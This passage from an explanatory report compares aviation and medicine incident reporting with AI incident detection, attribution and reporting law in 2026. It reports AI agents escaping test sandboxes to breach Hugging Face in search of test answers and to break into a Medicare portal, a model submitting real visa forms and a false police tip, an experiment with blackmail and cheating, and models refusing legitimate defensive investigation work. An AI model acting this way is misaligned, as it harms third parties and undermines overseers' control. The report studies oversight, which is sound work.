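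The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By its fiftieth anniversary it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports. These totals are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, because reporting is voluntary. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and a rise can mean only that more people have heard of the system.

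The reporting system is also national. Britain, Canada, Brazil and Japan have set up similar ones, and their operators share experience in an informal group. No international body collects the world's aviation near misses the way NASA collects American ones.

### How VigiBase finds a dangerous medicine

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Doctors in several countries saw cases before anyone connected them. In 1968 the WHO began an international monitoring programme so that countries could pool reports of suspected side effects. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs the programme's database, VigiBase, which holds more than 40 million reports from over 150 countries. Doctors, patients and companies report to their national authorities, which forward the reports to Uppsala.

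No one could investigate 40 million cases as if they were air crashes. Instead, the centre compares how often a medicine and a reaction appear together with how often they would do so if the two were unrelated. The expected number is

expected reports = (reports about the medicine × reports of the reaction) ÷ all reports.

Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 reports. A new painkiller appears in 2,000 of them and liver failure in 5,000. If the drug and liver failure were unrelated, about 2,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 reports would mention both. Instead, 40 mention both, four times as many as expected.

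A ratio of four could still be chance if the numbers were very small, so the centre uses a more cautious measure called the information component. It adds one half to both numbers and takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

log₂(40.5 ÷ 10.5) ≈ 1.95.

A score of zero means there are as many reports as expected, and each further point means twice as many. The centre looks at the bottom of the range of plausible values, here about 1.4. Because that is above zero, the combination deserves attention. With one report where 0.1 were expected, the ratio of actual to expected reports would be ten, but the bottom of the range would be about −2.5, so the centre would not flag the combination.

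A flagged combination is only a lead, so specialists read the individual reports to see whether the liver failed after the patient started the painkiller, and whether another medicine or an existing illness could explain the failure.

Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that typically 94% of side effects go unreported. If doctors underreport all medicines and reactions equally, the ratio of reported to expected cases stays the same, but it is less certain because there are fewer reports. With a twentieth as many reports, the painkiller would have 2 cases where 0.5 were expected. The ratio would still be four, but the method would no longer flag it.

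Uneven reporting is a worse problem. Imagine a harmless medicine with 10 reports of liver failure, the number expected. A newspaper suggests that it damages the liver, doctors start to report three times as many of the cases they see, and the medicine now looks dangerous. Uneven reporting can also hide a real danger. If a medicine doubles the risk of liver failure, but doctors blame the illness it treats and report only half as many of the cases, the number of reports looks normal. VigiBase also cannot show a patient's actual risk, because it does not record how many people took the medicine without any problems.

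People report some kinds of incident much more often. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the FAA's systems. A bird strike often leaves a dent with an obvious cause, whereas a doctor may never suspect that a medicine has made a patient sick.

### Whether these systems make people safer

The aviation accident rate fell 65%, from 3.72 per million flights in 2005 to 1.32 in 2025. IATA credits safety management, technology, training and safety culture, and doesn't try to separate their effects.

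It might be impossible to separate the effect of learning from accidents from the effect of better technology, because some of the technology came out of the accidents. After the TWA crash in Virginia, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. NASA's reports contributed to the system that prevents mid-air collisions. They also helped produce the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, which needed no new technology. NASA admits that the number of accidents it has prevented is "unknowable".

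Regional figures don't show whether completing investigations lowers accident rates either. Africa has the lowest share of completed investigations and the highest accident rate, 9.37 per million flights over five years. But the former Soviet republics complete the largest share and have an accident rate of 2.26, well above the world average of 1.27, while North Asia completes only 67% and has a rate of 0.18. This is not surprising if the system works as intended, since a good report from Kazakhstan helps airlines everywhere that fly the same aircraft.

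Single cases are more persuasive. An Air France jet crashed into the South Atlantic in 2009, and searchers took nearly two years to find the wreckage. The investigation led to changes in aircraft parts, flight recorders and pilot training. Investigators needed the jet's own recorders to know precisely which changes to recommend.

Medicines offer similar evidence. In August 1998 the United States approved a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in children. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. Officials suspended the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Reporting is less effective when a drug causes a condition that is already common, because the extra cases do not stand out. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but its maker withdrew it only in 2004,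 after a clinical trial had revealed the danger.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied 462 medicines that at least one country had withdrawn because of side effects between 1953 and 2013. In 72% of cases the evidence was reports about individual patients. This is good evidence that reports lead to action, but much weaker evidence that the system has improved, because the typical delay between the first report and the first withdrawal was six years and did not consistently shorten over time. Most of these decisions also rested on national reports or medical journals, so they can't all be credited to VigiBase. Better laboratory tests and larger trials have also kept some dangerous medicines off the market.

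### What would be different with AI

Aviation is a popular model for AI safety, and Singapore's digital minister is among those who have cited it (CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026)). The comparison holds in one respect. Hundreds of airlines fly the same few types of aircraft, and millions of customers use the same few AI models, so a fault that one user discovers probably affects the others. But an aircraft type stays in service for decades and regulators must approve changes to it, whereas a developer can alter an AI model overnight and may have retired it before a twelve-month investigation ends. Unless investigators found weaknesses that newer models share, their reports would be mostly of historical interest.

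AI developers also lack some of the reasons airlines have to share incident reports. A crash frightens passengers away from every airline, and a report of a faulty sensor does not help a competitor build a better airline, whereas a candid report about an AI agent can expose its developer's secrets. AI reports are also harder to anonymize. NASA can protect a pilot by removing the name because there are many thousands of pilots, but if only five companies could have built a certain agent, its abilities might identify the developer.

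The causes of AI incidents are also harder to find. Investigators of a crash can draw on flight recorders, wreckage and well-understood physics. Investigators of an AI incident may have logs of every command an agent gave and still not know why it gave them. Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as immature. The statistical approach from medicine may therefore be more useful at first, because it can identify a dangerous product before anyone understands how it causes harm. In the grid example, analysts could check whether one maintenance agent accounts for an unusually large share of reports about unauthorised commands. They would need thousands of reports in a common format and would face the same problems with publicity and uneven reporting as VigiBase.

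Even a good investigation may not lead to action in time, as two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused the flight-control software on a Lion Air jet to push the nose down repeatedly, and the jet crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely, but their report to the mechanics left out important details. Indonesia published its preliminary report within a month of the crash, but regulators did not ground the aircraft worldwide until after an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed in March 2019 for much the same reason, killing 157 people. Boeing was still working on a correction to the software at the time.

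Trust may take the longest to build. NASA's system began with a respected operator outside the regulator and a written promise about penalties, and it still took decades to grow from 400 reports a month to its present volume. AI has no such operator yet, and developers have no comparable safe harbour, a legal promise that a candid report will not be used, or not fully used, against whoever files it. A new reporting system for AI incidents would probably receive few reports in its first years, but that would not be evidence that little was going wrong.

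## How serious AI incidents come to light

Several of the AI incidents that became public in 2026 had gone unnoticed for weeks or months, and in most of them the affected organisation found out only because a developer told it. The four best-documented cases all happened while companies were training or testing their own models, not while customers were using them.

### The breach of Hugging Face

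Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have stayed inside an isolated test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. The agents reached some internal datasets and obtained credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to a system.

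The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, its monitoring software linked several warning signs, and its staff then shut the intruder out. They had concluded that the intruder was an AI agent but did not know whose, so the company told the public and law enforcement without naming a culprit.

OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, after a security alert, its staff noticed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network but did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI named itself publicly on 21 July. It also notified the EU's AI Office.

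OpenAI gave its own monitoring more credit in its first account than in its later one. In the July announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But its later technical report shows that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and that separate activity on 19 July had triggered it, not the break-in, which had begun ten days earlier.

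### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

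Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a weakness. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

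The news therefore took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI recorded the breach within 54 days, then took at least 29 more to write to Australia. The Australian government took the last nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. An international alert system could have shortened the second and third delays, but not the first, because OpenAI had no recorded breach to report until August.

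Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly complained that OpenAI had taken too long, ABC News reports in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its own investigation, as Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

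### Visa forms and a false murder tip

Two of Anthropic's cases did less damage but were just as hard to notice. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one test in which a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. This happened 20 times. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported them to the government.

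EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one visa application in May and 19 in August. If someone had noticed the first, Anthropic could probably have prevented the rest.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which described the homicide and had a form for sending information to the police. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told it not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not told it to avoid forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*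 (2026).

Anthropic detected the tip in late September, told the police in early October and published both cases on 9 October. The police had flagged the message as spam and never passed it on to investigators, but they still called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

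The State Department and the police each had the evidence on file from the first day, but neither seems to have realised that an AI model had sent it.

### How long it took

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 9 July | 20 July (11 days) | 20 July (11 days) | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July (12 days) |
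| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (up to 54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | By 24 September (97 days) |
| Police tip | 18 July | Late September (about 10 weeks) | Early October (about 11 weeks) | 9 October (83 days) |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October (over four months after the first) |

The Hugging Face case was the only one in which the victim noticed, and the only one in which everyone involved knew within two weeks. This may be due more to the size of the break-in than to the victim's alertness, since thousands of hostile actions are much harder to overlook than one visa form.

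By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents had misbehaved, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, before the Hugging Face breach, which led the company to review its agents' past activity. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited almost two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

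These delays probably understate how long incidents take to find, because the table can't include incidents that nobody has noticed yet. If an agent misbehaved in June and nobody has noticed by December, its case is missing.

### What developers see in their logs

A developer that runs its own model can record everything the model reads, writes and does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Fast filters check a model's inputs and outputs as it runs. Slower programs examine whatever the filters flag more closely, and periodic reviews of old logs can find patterns the other checks missed.

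The Medicare breach and several Anthropic cases came to light through such reviews. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four incidents, or about one for every 120 million transcripts. When incidents are this rare, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, Anthropic would have to check about 48,000 harmless transcripts to find four real incidents.

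Developers also have to know what to look for. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach, other developers soon found evidence in their existing records of similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

Even good monitoring inside a company leaves gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI services in the cloud which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The signs of a single failure may also be scattered among the developer, a cloud provider and the company that built the application, so that none of them can see all the signs. More logging would help, but the logs contain customers' private conversations. AI developers also have no widely used system for tracking near misses.

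A developer that finds an incident in its own logs also decides how serious it was and whether to tell anyone. If a company reports few incidents, outsiders can't easily tell whether it had few or didn't look very hard for them.

### What people outside the developer notice

**Affected organisations** see the damage, which the developer's logs may not show. They can respond quickly if the intruder causes a disturbance, but may notice little if it does not, as in the Medicare breach. Investigating also takes skilled staff and computers that a small hospital would not have. Hugging Face used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Its staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company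 Z.ai and ran it on their own computers.

**Outside evaluators** test models for dangerous abilities, often with some safeguards switched off, so they may see misbehaviour before customers do. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An evaluator has less reason than a developer to keep quiet about a model's failures, but as much reason to keep quiet about its own mistakes. All four incidents in Anthropic's transcripts occurred in tests built by one outside partner, whose test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

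Evaluators can test only the models that developers give them. The model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that only a few OpenAI employees had access to.

**Users** notice when a system gives them a bad answer or does something they didn't ask for, but seldom know why. Sidhu and colleagues observe that some harms are too spread out for the developer or the company using the model to detect, which leaves only the people affected to notice them. Those people may complain to the company, call the police or go to a newspaper, and it can take a while before anyone connects their reports.

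**Whistleblowers** can reveal that a company knew about an incident and chose not to report it, which outsiders cannot see. They do not seem to have played much part in 2026. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. It sees this as a sign of gaps in the law, since several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Whistleblowers may be missing from that list because there was nothing to reveal, because employees were afraid to speak, or because they went to a regulator privately.

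### When no developer keeps a log

All of this monitoring depends on someone with access to the model's activity. The developer of an open model cannot see what other people's copies of it do. If the company in the grid example had built its agent on an open model, the model's developer would not have seen the command to disconnect the substation. The company that sold the agent and the grid operator might each have a log. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including those who adapt and deploy a model.

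That works for businesses. But someone who runs an agent at home may keep no records, and someone who uses one to attack others is unlikely to report it. In those cases, the only evidence is the traces the agent leaves on other people's systems.

The gap could be large. Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that about half of the agents people downloaded could operate in unrestricted environments. They also cite researchers at the University of Toronto, who showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from one device to the next. Matias and Zhang consider this demonstration more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. In that breach, OpenAI could at least search its records and shut its model down.

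### Databases built from the news

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents from around the world. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans news reports automatically. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, also accepts submissions and encourages them by ranking contributors. It includes any alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. The OECD's monitor uses its organisation's stricter definition of an incident and lists potential dangers separately as hazards.

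The two incident databases cover many companies and countries, which no developer can do. But they contain only what someone has published, so the Medicare breach could not have appeared in either during the three months when knowing about it would have been most useful. They are also more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow, widespread harm.

Some of the monitor's entries describe experiments rather than accidents. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, describes an experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail and cheating in simulations. Nobody was harmed. Such research is worth recording, but anyone who adds up all the entries to show how dangerous AI has become will count it alongside real injuries.

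### Why the counts mislead

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify four problems with raw counts and suggest a way of dealing with each:

1. **There is no standard way to count.** One person may record a faulty agent as a single incident while another records each of its thousand victims. Analysts should therefore start with a precise question that says who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count and over what period.
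2. **More incidents may just mean more use.** Suppose the number of times agents delete a customer's files by mistake rises from 100 to 150 a year, while the number of tasks they perform rises from one million to three million. The harm has grown by half, but the rate has fallen from 100 per million tasks to 50. Analysts should estimate harm and use separately.
3. **Missing data can look like safety.** A country with no reports may have no incidents or nobody collecting them. If the plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give a number.
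4. **Totals depend on who reports.** Trends are more reliable than totals, provided that the bias stays the same. If people always report 12% of incidents, then twice as many reports mean twice as many incidents.

In the framework's own case study, the size of the increase depends heavily on what is counted. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the number of conversations described in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, and three were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Most of the increase in conversations probably came from these composites, so it partly reflects what a company chose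 to publish.

An invented example shows how incidents disappear before they reach a database. Suppose 1,000 serious events happen in a year. People notice 60% of them, recognise 50% of those as reportable, and report 40% of the ones they recognise:

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 120 reports.

The next year, better monitoring raises the share of events that people notice from 60% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the number of reports rises from 120 to 180. A newspaper could truthfully write that reports of serious AI incidents had risen by 50%, although AI was exactly as dangerous as before. If the number of events had also fallen by a third, from 1,000 to 667, there would have been 120 reports again, and nobody would have seen the progress.

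Something like the first of these probably happened in 2026. Developers began to search old logs after the Hugging Face breach, so the number of known incidents would have risen sharply even if agents had become no more likely to misbehave. Comparing trends does not correct for this, because the bias changed. Agents may well have become more dangerous too, since they are more capable and more people use them, but the counts cannot show by how much.

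Statisticians sometimes estimate how many cases nobody has found by comparing two independent lists. Suppose developers find 60 incidents in their logs and outsiders report 50, with 30 on both lists. The developers have found 30 of the outsiders' 50, or 60%. If they have also found 60% of all incidents, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 are on neither list. With AI incidents the lists are not really independent, because a public report prompts developers to search their logs for the same thing. This inflates the overlap, so the estimate of missed incidents is too low.

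### How to tell that an AI agent acted, and whose it was

An organisation that finds an intruder in its systems has to work out whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. Hugging Face judged this by the volume and pattern of activity. The intruder had carried out many thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments. According to Forlini, most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed, but it very quickly replaced each failed attempt with another. Ordinary hacking software can also try thousands of things, but it is less able to change its approach when they fail.

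The intruder's choice of data was another clue. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf observed that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets, not looking for anything a human attacker could sell.

A single action provides much less evidence. The message to the Philadelphia police was three short sentences of ordinary English, and people send false tips too.

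Finding out whose agent it was is harder still. Hugging Face could not even tell whether the model behind the attack was commercial or open, and its own records were not enough to identify whose agent it was until it compared them with what OpenAI had. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account at another company that OpenAI knew its agents had used.

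The agents had used other people's accounts on four services in all, so a victim who traced the connections without OpenAI's help might have blamed an innocent customer. Even after the companies agreed on who was responsible, their first public descriptions of how the agents got in differed materially, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out.

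This went comparatively well because both companies had kept records and were willing to share them within a day. A power company in another country would not know which developer to call. It could ask all of them, but it might not want five foreign companies to know about its weaknesses, and they would have little reason to answer. An international contact point could pass a short description of the traces to every major developer in confidence and ask each to search its logs. If all of them found nothing, the agent might have run on an open model, or a developer might have missed it or lied.

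GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution of agents and specifying which data developers must keep. One possibility is for every agent to identify its operator when it connects to another system. This would help with honest mistakes such as the visa applications, but it would be less useful against an agent that acts through someone else's account or a person who deliberately removes that identification.

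Finding the operator doesn't explain why the agent acted. An agent that hacks into a hospital's network on its own initiative may leave the same traces as one following a criminal's orders, but only the first case is a control incident. To tell them apart, investigators need the operator's records of the instructions the agent received, and the operator may not have kept any.

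## Which AI incidents must be reported, and which should alert other countries

A developer that finds an incident in its logs must work out whether any law requires it to report it. After the Hugging Face breach, California law did not require a report, and it was unclear whether EU law did. Most reporting laws apply only after a listed kind of harm has occurred, and the breach did little harm of those kinds. Whether to warn other countries is a separate decision, and governments have no agreed rule for it.

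### The European rules

The OECD's definitions aren't legally binding, but they are close to those in the EU's AI Act, which binds companies. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that the OECD based its working definition of an incident partly on the definition of a serious incident then proposed for the Act. But the wording differs. For example, the OECD's definition refers to an "event" and the Act's to an "incident", so a company can't assume that an entry in the OECD's monitor is also an incident under the Act.

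Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

1. A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
2. Critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption.
3. Someone breaches obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.
4. Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

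Two separate duties use this definition. One applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, as Hennis (2026) explains in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Article 55 requires them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

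The other duty, in Article 73, requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities (the law firm Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). It was due to apply from August 2026.

Under the draft guidance, companies need considerable judgement to decide whether an incident is "serious". For environmental harm, they should consider the prior condition of the environment and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. For example, a company whose AI system let a factory pollute a river would need to know how clean the river was before the pollution.

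The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes a little further than the Act. It covers near misses, which Hennis finds the Act never mentions. Companies that sign the code must consider near misses when they look for risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model, but they don't have to report it to the AI Office. Gomez and colleagues note that under the code, companies unsure of an incident's cause may report it if the AI system is reasonably likely to have caused it, or if someone has died and they suspect the system was the cause.

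### The American rules

California's SB 53, the main American law in force, requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
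3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Only the fourth applies before anyone is harmed. Fischer and Presta report that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and use essentially the same definition. They find that no breakout by an AI agent has yet clearly met that definition.

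In October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA) issued guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, that instead defines a control incident by what the agent does. An event counts if the agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise explicit or implicit limits that its operator set to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The definition excludes cases where an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding commands in a web page.

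Hoefer explains that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Developers can report both kinds of event to the three agencies. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

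The White House has asked for more. In October its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and similar events to the government. But Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The demand therefore depends on the government's influence over the companies, which is considerable but could disappear if the administration changes.

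### Which rules the Hugging Face breach met

| Rule | Legal status in December 2026 | What it covers | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Guidance | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Probably an incident, but not a serious one |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding and in force | The four results in Article 3(49) | Disputed |
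| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The same serious incidents, plus internal use of near misses | Probably at least a near miss |
| California's SB 53 | Binding and in force | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same as California's law | Too early for either law, and probably below the threshold |
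| US federal guidance | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | Fits the definition, but happened three months earlier |
| White House demand | No clear legal basis | Incidents involving a developer's models | Fits, but happened three months earlier |

GovAI reports the view of California's officials, and it is easy to see how they could reach it. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth kind is the closest fit because the agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, but it requires deceiving the developer, which is different from getting past a barrier.

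The European position is less settled. Fischer and Presta observe that the breach caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, so Article 3(49) arguably does not cover it. But the Commission has said in non-binding guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

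Under both laws, the duty to report depends partly on luck. If the datasets that the agents reached had contained thousands of people's medical records, the breach could have counted as an infringement of fundamental rights, since EU law protects personal data. Yet the agents' behaviour and the failure of OpenAI's safeguards would have been the same. The contents of the stolen files are therefore a poor test for a law meant to reveal dangerous AI systems, though a law meant to compensate victims can reasonably depend on the harm.

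OpenAI reported another incident to the Commission that it may not have had to report. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. Hennis doubts that this met the definition either, and suggests why a company might report it anyway. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI had also just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

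Such goodwill is useful but easily lost. OpenAI may not have been required to give notice, and an investigation of the Hugging Face breach followed. The investigation may be entirely justified, but other companies will see what happened, and the next developer with a borderline case has a reason to ask its lawyers whether it can avoid reporting.

### Eight questions before warning other countries

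A report to a regulator does not automatically reach anyone abroad. Gomez and colleagues compared rules for health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields to design a procedure for deciding when it should. They reduced 27 possible factors to eight criteria, which an official works through in sequence to reach one of three decisions. "Escalate" means that states need to coordinate, "alert" is a milder warning that means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary.

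1. **Did AI help cause the incident?** If not, the official discards it. If the evidence is thin, the official keeps the case open and looks for more.
2. **Is the AI system within the rules?** Some laws exclude military systems. The framework adds no exclusions of its own, but an official has to follow those in the law.
3. **Is this one of three emergencies?** An official escalates at once if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The same applies if a dangerous model's weights have leaked and nobody has confirmed that the leak is contained, or if the developer has no confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down.
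4. **Is it part of a pattern?** If a recent incident or near miss has the same underlying cause, the official assesses them together.
5. **How bad is the harm?** The official first checks whether it belongs to a recognized category, such as physical harm, financial loss or loss of privacy, then rates it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A rating of 4 or 5 in any category leads to escalation.
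6. **Does stopping its spread require other countries?** If it has harmed people in at least two countries, the official escalates. If the harm is still spreading across borders, the official escalates when containing it requires action abroad or when the damage is irreversible, and otherwise sends an alert.
7. **Will permanent damage affect other countries?** This covers incidents that are over but have lasting effects elsewhere.
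8. **Was it a dangerous near miss?** If the harm would have rated 4 or 5, and the same failure could occur in another developer's system or another country, the official sends an alert. Otherwise the official discards the case.

An official can answer the third question early because, like the health regulations' always-notify list, it requires no estimate of the harm. Identifying the first emergency still takes judgement. People ask chatbots about toxins and viruses for many legitimate reasons, so someone has to decide when an answer becomes expert help with a weapon.

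The paper is inconsistent about the fifth question. In its flowchart, a rating of 4 or 5 is enough for escalation, but elsewhere the paper also requires that the harm has spread across borders. The difference matters for a disaster within one country. If a hospital's own diagnostic software killed twenty patients but posed no danger abroad, under the flowchart other governments would still coordinate a response.

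The seventh question relies on a more careful analysis of "irreversible" by Gomez and colleagues, who divide recovery into four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the damage to society. At each stage, D is the share of the earlier situation that nobody can recover, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). For instance, if someone poisons a model's training data, the developer may be able to block the source within hours, so D is close to 0 at the first stage. But the false information is already in the model's weights, and the only way to remove it may be to retrain the model at great expense.

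In the first hours nobody knows D, so officials use the highest value that fits the first report and lower it later. This reasoning comes from environmental economics, which holds that when damage may be permanent and its extent is uncertain, there is value in keeping every response available until better information arrives. If officials play down an incident too early, they may lose the chance to contain it.

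### The grid example, step by step

Suppose officials had applied these questions to the grid example from the start. When the engineer cancels the first command, AI is clearly the cause, but the power company can still switch the agent off, so this is not an emergency under the third question. There is also no earlier case and no harm. At the eighth question, the official has to consider what would have happened if the engineer had not cancelled the command. A hospital would have lost power, which could well have been severe, and the same agent is running in five other countries. These answers lead to an alert a month before the first blackout, while the binding laws above would not have required even a report.

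The forty-minute blackout is harder to classify. It has the same technical cause as the cancelled command, but the framework looks back only about 30 days for technical causes, so the earlier case may just have fallen outside that period. The harm is moderate and limited to one country. If the official thinks the danger is still spreading, they escalate, because other governments have to act to contain it. If they treat the blackout as finished, they would probably only send an alert. The death in the third country leads to escalation under either reading of the fifth question, because people in two countries have now been harmed.

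### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten cases. Five led to escalation and two to an alert, and they discarded three.

| Case | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Pattern of harm across borders |
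| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm among users | Escalate | Pattern of harm across borders |
| An AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be dangerous on a larger scale |
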